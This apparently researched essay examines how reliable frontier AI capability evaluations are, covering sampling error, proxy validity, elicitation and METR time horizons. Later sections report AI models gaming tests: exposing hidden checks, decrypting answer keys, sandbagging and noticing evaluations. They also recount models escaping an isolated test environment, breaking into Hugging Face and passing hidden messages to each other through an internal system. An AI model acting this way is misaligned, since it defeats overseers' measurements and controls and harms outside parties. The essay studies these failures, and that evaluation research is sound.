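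Mythos 5.1 scored 36 points higher than the virologists, so none of this casts doubt on whether it beat them. But on one of the long-form tasks it scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80. If scores on that task vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10 (an invented figure), Anthropic would need about 380 runs to reduce the margin of error to 0.01. With fewer runs, chance could determine whether a rule requiring stricter safeguards above 0.80 applied.

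The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same failed experiment, a model that gets one right will tend to get the others right, so the ten provide little more information than one. Miller found that, on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

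Many published error bars are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical test software are 40% to 60% too small.

When a model fails all ten attempts, *s* = 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never do the task. A better method is to find the highest success rate that would still produce ten straight failures at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 26%. So a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about a quarter, and an attacker may be able to try more than ten times.

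Twenty failures in a row bring the upper limit on the model's success rate down to 14%, and 100 bring it down to 3%. To show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row. They rarely have time for that. SecureBio, for example, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its preliminary findings four days later (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

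Anthropic's DNA screening result has a similar weakness. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one pathogen out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% if the ten pathogens are treated as a random sample. It met all the criteria for that pathogen only once, and this was enough for the pathogen to count as a success. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time. A threshold defined as a number of pathogens therefore means little unless it also fixes the number of attempts.

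### A test with 21 experiments

OpenAI's Bio-Probe, a new test, uses only 21 unpublished experimental results, according to the company's description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The results came from seven academics, who did the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model being tested reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help biologists decide which experiments are worth doing. OpenAI calls the test internal and exploratory.

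The answers are probabilities, and the simplest way to score them is to count an answer as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. Suppose a model got 15 of the 21 right, or 71%. The standard error would be about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from 52% to 91%, so the model could be anywhere from barely better than a coin toss to better than most specialists.

Seven academics supplied the 21 results, an average of three each. Experiments from one laboratory may share an organism, a method and a line of thinking, so a model that predicts one correctly may well predict the others. Running the model repeatedly on the same experiments would not add independent results. For equal groups of three, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. A correlation of 0.5 would double the variance, making the 21 results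 equivalent to about ten independent ones. The range would then be 44% to 99%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. With a perfect correlation, there would in effect be only seven results.

Another option is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. This method uses more of the information in each answer because it distinguishes a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

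Under either method, evaluators need to know how often the hypotheses were right, because researchers tend to test ideas they believe in. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported the hypothesis, a model that answered yes every time would also be right 71% of the time. A model with no knowledge of biology could beat a Brier score of 0.25 by always giving a probability of 71%, which would score 0.20.

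### The same test run two ways

In 2026 Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. It published the scores of two earlier models on both versions.

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The two versions of the test rank Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in opposite orders. Anthropic considers the versions equivalent and does not think the differences in score reflect a real difference in CB-1 capabilities. That is a sensible reading, but it counts against using the score as a limit. A rule that restricted any model scoring above 0.57 would restrict only Mythos 5 if it used the updated version and only Opus 5 if it used the older one.

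Sampling error could explain much of the gap. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each model answers 279 questions once, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 3 points. Mythos 5's 4-point lead on the updated version would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +10. Repeated runs would narrow the interval and might show that this lead is real, but Opus 5 would still lead on the other version.

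SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test. They had the same underlying model but different safeguards, and scored between 59% and 62%. That three-point spread is as large as the improvement SecureBio reported over the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. One reason for the spread may be that SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses, so variants that refuse different questions are scored on slightly different sets of questions. Refusals aside, *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, warns that the same model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

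The ranking of models in Anthropic's virus shell test also depended on the conditions. Evaluators ran the test in five ways, some of which supplied a protein model or training data. Mythos 5.1 came first in two and slightly behind Opus 5 in another two.

### Scores above the line

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test and beat 94% of the virologists on questions chosen for their specialities. The best models of late 2026 score about 60%. The only reference point for interpreting these scores is the expert average, which models passed long ago. Nobody has established what a model that scores 60% can help a person do that a model that scores 45% cannot. The test is therefore saturated for the purpose of ruling out CB-1, even though scores can still rise.

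Epoch AI found that public biology benchmarks saturate quickly and that their implications for real risk are uncertain. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards, because the results made the danger plausible, and it thought reducing the uncertainty might require harder tests. This argument supports precaution, but it doesn't show when a higher score should lead to further restrictions.

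More capable models do not always score higher on every test. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's own results, with slight declines on the tests for the company's High level and small gains on those for Critical. OpenAI rated the model High for biology.

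Automated tests of AI research have also become saturated. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human results on many of them, and Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1 because they no longer contribute much to its decisions.

### What the proxy leaves out

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary quiz, for example, may measure vocabulary well but intelligence poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and warned that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to policies that lack solid evidence. Most AI researchers nevertheless treat a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

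The usual way to check a proxy is to compare it with the outcome it stands for. A driving school, for example, can check whether people who do well in its simulator have fewer accidents. Evaluators cannot observe whether models with high virology scores cause more pandemics, so they have to rely on indirect checks.

Anthropic plans to stop using its DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the models' designs would work biologically. The automatic grader can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus. All the models got full marks on two criteria about making the DNA and getting it past the screening. Their scores differed on how well the pieces would fit together and function, which is the part of the grading Anthropic trusts least.

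A grader that errs in both directions also hides progress. Suppose it passes 70% of the designs that would work and 30% of those that would not. If 10% of a model's designs work, the pass rate is 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 30% = 34%. If a later model doubles the share of working designs to 20%, the pass rate rises only to 38%, a four-point change that nobody could distinguish from noise on a small test.

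SecureBio, which developed the screening test, thinks more highly of this kind of task. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with human experts on several tasks from a benchmark called ABC-Bench. All the tasks involved programming in Python, and models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding, so a high score could reflect programming skill more than knowledge of biology. The experts were most competitive at evading DNA screening, which took biological creativity, and SecureBio suggested that this task may be more relevant to biosecurity. If so, the task that best isolates the worrying skill is also hard for a program to grade.

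One remedy is to try the model's work in a real laboratory. SecureBio did this for a task in which models write instructions for a liquid-handling robot. It ran instructions from a single model, GPT-o4-mini-high, on an industry-standard robot. Such a test is much closer to the real activity than grading a written answer, but it is slow, and researchers can do it only for tasks that are safe to carry out.

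Some evidence supports using the virology test as a proxy. Its newer version makes the answer harder to find by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the model had depended on shortcuts, its score should have dropped, so the result supports the view that it can answer troubleshooting questions. The result does not show whether those answers enable a beginner to complete the work. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for refusals, cites a randomised trial with novices as evidence of an important gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and ability in the laboratory, though the trial also suggested that AI could help somewhat.

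*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found no single test that could serve as the main indicator of biological risk. It had one for cybersecurity, a simulated network called TLO in which a model carries out an attack. In biology, the paper found that how much AI helped depended on the stage of the work. Help with information was large and already saturated, help with design was substantial and still growing, and help with carrying out a whole project was low and uncertain. A high score at one stage therefore does not show how much AI helps at the others.

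### When the answers have leaked

A test score can also be too high because the model's training data included the questions or very similar ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists this contamination among the reasons to read biology benchmarks with caution, along with the risk that developers train models to do well on the benchmark itself.

The clearest recent example is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

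Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is far too large to be chance, even with a margin of error of about 21 points for a sample of 20. Contamination may not explain all of it, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI could separate the two causes by testing a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model did equally well on both, the sets would be about equally hard, and contamination would explain the difference in Astra's scores. The lower score did not show that Astra was harmless, since it discovered two unreported flaws while working on the 20.

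### Better tests and what they still miss

Evaluators have built tests to avoid these problems, and Anthropic's RNA test is one of the best. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished measurements of RNA sequences, so no model can have memorised them. The model receives some sequences with their scores but is not told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno then grades the answers against the truth, so the grades don't depend on someone judging whether an answer sounds right.

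Since 2018, Dyno has also given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and each model had a similar time limit and eight attempts. On average, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of participants in both parts of the task, and above the 90th in prediction. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. This result is much stronger evidence of a relevant skill than a score on exam questions.

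Fifty-seven people are still a small sample. The 75th percentile among them could be from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the pool they came from. The best of the 57 would typically be in the top 2% of that pool, but CB-2 concerns specialists who may number only in the hundreds worldwide. Few of those specialists are valuable because of what they can do in three hours with a dataset. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator of one necessary skill.

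The original scoring is also becoming less useful for telling recent models apart. Anthropic has found that two newer measures do this better: prediction of the best 5% of sequences, and the quality of a model's typical design rather than its best one. It has not set a threshold for either and still uses the one on the older measures, partly to keep the comparison with people fair.

Harder versions of such tests tend to lack comparable human results. Anthropic also gave models 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, which is closer to how research projects work. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but the human participants never had such help, so their results can't be compared with the model's. The virus shell test, which uses 1,000 unpublished sequences, has no human baseline.

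OpenAI has had the same difficulty with longer tasks. Turner quotes its account of a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work that would take several weeks. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation covers many of the steps that question-and-answer tests leave out, but it assumes a well-equipped laboratory that an amateur would not have. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for a worrying result.

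## Why a score may not show what the model can do

Ruling out a dangerous capability depends on an assumption: a model that has the capability will pass the test. In the invented cell-culture example, the evaluators began with a 10% suspicion and every dangerous model passed the quiz, so a failure cleared a model completely. Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten fails because the evaluators did not get its best performance. Harmless models still fail 20% of the time, so the suspicion after a failure is

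(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.05.

If two dangerous models in ten fail, they fail as often as harmless ones, so the quiz is useless and the suspicion stays at 10%. Adding questions would reduce the sampling error but would not fix this problem.

### Getting the best performance

Evaluators can often raise a model's score without changing the model, by rewriting the instructions, adding tools or letting it work for longer. They can also train it further on similar tasks. Customers and criminals can do much of this after release. A score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have abilities that AI researchers do not know about.

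A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from hacking. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A company that restricted models scoring above 50% would have cleared GPT-4 Turbo after the first result, even though the model could exceed that threshold with a better scaffold.

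Letting a model run longer is an even simpler way to raise its score. Evaluators usually limit a run by the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which an attacker could easily afford.

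In these tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates what that could mean for a threshold with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, the model would reach 60% at about 2.4 billion tokens, for something like $500 an attempt. The success rate might level off long before then, but an evaluator who stopped at 50 million tokens would not know whether it did.

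Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of how long a hacking task the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to break into The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which used TLO and a simulated industrial control system, found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

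AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress on its shorter hacking tasks. Without it, models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but a low score under it is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Extra computing does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) brought together results for 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, the models had 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget and could submit answers repeatedly. They received feedback on whether each answer was right in only one of the experiment's two versions. Repeated tries helped on every benchmark, but feedback mattered most where a model could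 use it to keep searching.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, scores from short runs may be far too low for hacking, where a model can see at once whether an attack works, but less so for written advice about biology. None of the seven benchmarks tests the skills needed for biological weapons, so the claim about biology is an inference.

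Larger gains are also possible. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they did not tune the scaffold to each model, which a determined attacker with one target would do.

### Helpful-only models

Refusals can also hide an ability, which is why companies test helpful-only models. Outside evaluators sometimes receive similar models. METR (2026) had access to both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

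Helpful-only models are imperfect substitutes. Anthropic reports that some still refuse or underperform, and that some of their flaws may be specific to the helpful-only version. Suppose a helpful-only model would get 60% of a test right but refuses a tenth of the questions at random. It scores 54% if the evaluators mark refusals as wrong. Leaving those questions out would bring the score back to 60%, but only because the refusals are random. Real refusals probably cluster on the most dangerous questions, which matter most for a threshold.

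Flaws specific to the helpful-only version are harder to correct for. The training that removes refusals may also make a model more careless or less well calibrated. An expert who sees it confidently propose a hopeless experiment may conclude that the underlying model has poor scientific judgement, although the released version might have caught the mistake. Evaluators can check for this by comparing both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only version does worse, its low score on the dangerous tasks is weaker evidence that the released model lacks the ability.

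Access to such a version gives evaluators an advantage over most attackers, who have to get past the refusals first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage would end if someone stole the model's weights. The thief could train the refusals away and then spend more time on the model than the evaluators did.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This worries them partly because the model could then underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. For instance, it might recognise a hacking test and give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. The company would then apply weaker safeguards than the model's real abilities require. For this error to occur, the model must both recognise the test and have some tendency to underperform on purpose, and there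 is much more evidence of recognition than of that tendency.

In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor of METR published a study of the clues that show a model it is being tested. They had AI agents explore 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a honeypot, a planted temptation to misbehave. Capability tests don't need such temptations, so these clues mostly reveal alignment tests. But a model that can tell them apart could in principle behave well on alignment tests and deliberately underperform on capability tests.

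The most quoted figure on evaluation awareness is 43%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It comes from automated behavioural audits, in which researchers put a model into many staged situations and examine what it does. An AI investigator looked at the model's internal workings in each transcript, and a judge model then gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 sandbagged, and no capability test contributed to it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which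 direction.

A few experiments have measured how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour, with mixed results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

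Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat and added a line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the headline comparison uses a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

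None of these results shows how many points evaluation awareness adds to or takes from a capability score, because they measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. To estimate that effect, evaluators could give a model equally difficult tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A large difference in scores would suggest that recognising the test affected performance. If there were no difference, the model might have performed at its full ability both times, or it might have recognised both sets of tasks as tests.

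### Scores that are too high

A score can also exceed a model's real ability if the model cheats. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret checks. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

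A MIRI review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), cites METR's report on February and March 2026, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing software from scratch. The effect on a score depends on how many of the successes involved cheating. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and cheats in 8 of those 50. It scores 50% if the evaluators accept the cheating, 42% if they count the eight attempts as failures, and 46% (42 of 92) if they discard them. The 42% could be too low, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the eight attempts if cheating had been impossible.

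Cheating can account for most of a model's successes. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the software test SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution rather than worked one out. If that judgement is right, a model with a reported score of 60% would have worked out its own solutions to only about 22% of the tasks. The auditor was also a language model and may have misjudged some cases.

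Asking a model not to cheat helps little. In a 2025 METR experiment whose results Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When told to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the model cheated in 95% of runs. Evaluators can close the loopholes they know about, but the more capable models then look for others. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Rogero reports that two attempts to recover the answers succeeded and sixteen failed.

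The most serious known case happened in July 2026. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, recounts that OpenAI was running an internal hacking test in an environment it believed was isolated. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet. They then gained wider access rights and moved from system to system. Eventually they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and obtained solutions to the test.

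There had been earlier signs. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months to pass messages to one another, and that they later gained administrator control of it. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the loopholes and resumed training, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

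Because the models took answers from Hugging Face, their test score was useless as a measure of whether they could do the tasks in the test. But the break-in showed that they could attack a real company's systems, which is much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than a high score would have been. Cheating can therefore help show that a model can hack, but it would not help show that a model has dangerous knowledge of biology, because a model can steal an answer key without knowing anything about viruses.

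### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with the wrong scaffold, too small a budget or too little training. They know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task may also succeed later, once a user adds the missing knowledge to the prompt. They regard the lack of an upper bound as a limit of any method that infers ability from behaviour, so more thorough testing would not remove it.

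The lower bound is less reliable than Barnett and Thiergart's argument suggests. It holds only if the model did the task honestly, and the incidents of 2026 show that evaluators cannot assume this. It also applies only to the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on similar questions, not success in a real attack.

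Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between upper bounds for misuse by people and for harm by a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than any attacker will, not find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle, at least against amateurs. It would be harder against a hostile state with skilled staff and a stolen copy of the model. A model acting against its developers' intentions might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out. The case against upper bounds is strongest for such a model, because evaluators have no human attacker whose skill they could try to match.

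A company could allow for abilities that a test missed by restricting a model well before its score reaches the level of concern, but to set that safety margin it would need to know how much the score can rise. On CyberSecEval 2, the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's result 14-fold in a single attempt. A margin that wide would lower a threshold of 50% to about 3.5% and restrict almost any useful model, while a twofold margin would have been too small to cover that rise. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which would show when more computing no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. That could justify a narrower margin for longer runs, but not for a better scaffold that nobody has written yet. As a precaution, Barnett and Thiergart want companies to set their limits much more conservatively than reliable tests would require.

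Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, is a more direct check on sandbagging. Evaluators train the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks and test it on the rest. The model probably had the ability already if a few examples raise its score sharply, and more likely lacks it if even extensive training has little effect. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has correct solutions to train on for superhuman abilities or for kinds of attack that no one has thought of. By that reasoning, fine-tuning is more useful for CB-1, which concerns known weapons, than for CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Even for known weapons, evaluators would have to assemble dangerous training material or use harmless substitutes, which are open to the same doubts as other proxies.

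Companies can also compare a new model with an older one that has been widely used without known catastrophe. If the two score the same, the new one may add little risk, even if both scores understate what the models can do. This works only if both scores are too low by about the same amount, and AISI's results suggest that they are not. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so two models with equal scores in short runs could differ considerably in long ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. If the models' scores stay close as budgets grow and then level off, the comparison is fairly good evidence for the scaffold and tasks tested. But it shows only that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and nobody has measured the old one's risk.

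Records of real use come closest to showing what evaluators want to know. After release, far more people try far more prompts and tools than any test team could, and some of them have a strong motive to misuse the model. Millions of harmless conversations are of little relevance, however, because evaluators need to know how many people seriously attempted an attack, and companies can see only some of those attempts. If ten groups had tried and all had failed, the true success rate could still be about 26%, as with ten failed runs in a test. Filters may have caused some of the failures, in which case the record does not apply to a stolen copy without them. The evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

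These checks weaken, but do not refute, Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a model's failure on a test provides no strong evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how often evaluators would have found the ability if it were there. In the cell-culture example, if evaluators found it in 99 out of 100 dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous despite failing the test would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models to hide a known ability and counting how often a separate team recovers it. But the estimate would apply only to abilities that someone knew how to hide, in models that hide them the way the researchers taught them to.

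## Time horizons and capability indexes: how wide the error bars are

A score of 60% on a virology test cannot be compared with 39% on a hacking test, and neither shows how fast models are improving. Two kinds of measure put many results on a single scale. METR's time horizon gives the length of task a model can complete, and a capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Both matter most for the AI research thresholds, where the older automated tests have saturated.

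### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

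METR measures how long the tasks take by hiring and timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. If several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives slow outliers less weight. For example, the geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher usually estimates the time. The models then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

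METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and it can be rearranged as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten to twenty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. A computer finds the *h* and β that best fit the passes and failures.

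For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The formula gives the model an 82% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 66% at a four-hour task and 30% at a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β. For this model, that is 12 hours divided by about 10, or roughly 70 minutes.

The same curve would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds and its 10% horizon at about 470 hours. METR publishes neither figure, and the data could not support them. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. But a threshold would have to specify some level of reliability, and the level that matters depends on the user. A company replacing an engineer needs a model that rarely fails, while a criminal who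 can try a hundred times may need one that succeeds only 10% of the time.

### The published intervals

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors admitted in a January note to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR then expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

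| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
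| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 has changed. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it as 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either.

The top of Opus 4.6's interval is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the uncertainty about this model covers about 15 months of progress. The ranking of models also depends on the reliability level chosen. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon.

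### Why the intervals widen at the top

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. If a draw leaves out the few long tasks that a strong model fails, the model's estimated horizon rises sharply.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on just five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. To estimate a 12-hour horizon precisely, METR would need many tasks that the model mostly fails. Without them, the upper part of the curve is largely extrapolated from easier tasks.

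A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results are strictly better. In the March note, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. A company that restricted models with a 50% horizon above 10 hours would have restricted Opus 4.6 on its original results but cleared it on the improved ones.

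A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the tasks whose text is publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

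The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

Nobody knows quite how to correct for this. METR's rough adjustment for noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for unrelated reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included them, which raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The published intervals include neither adjustment.

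### Models beyond the range of the tasks

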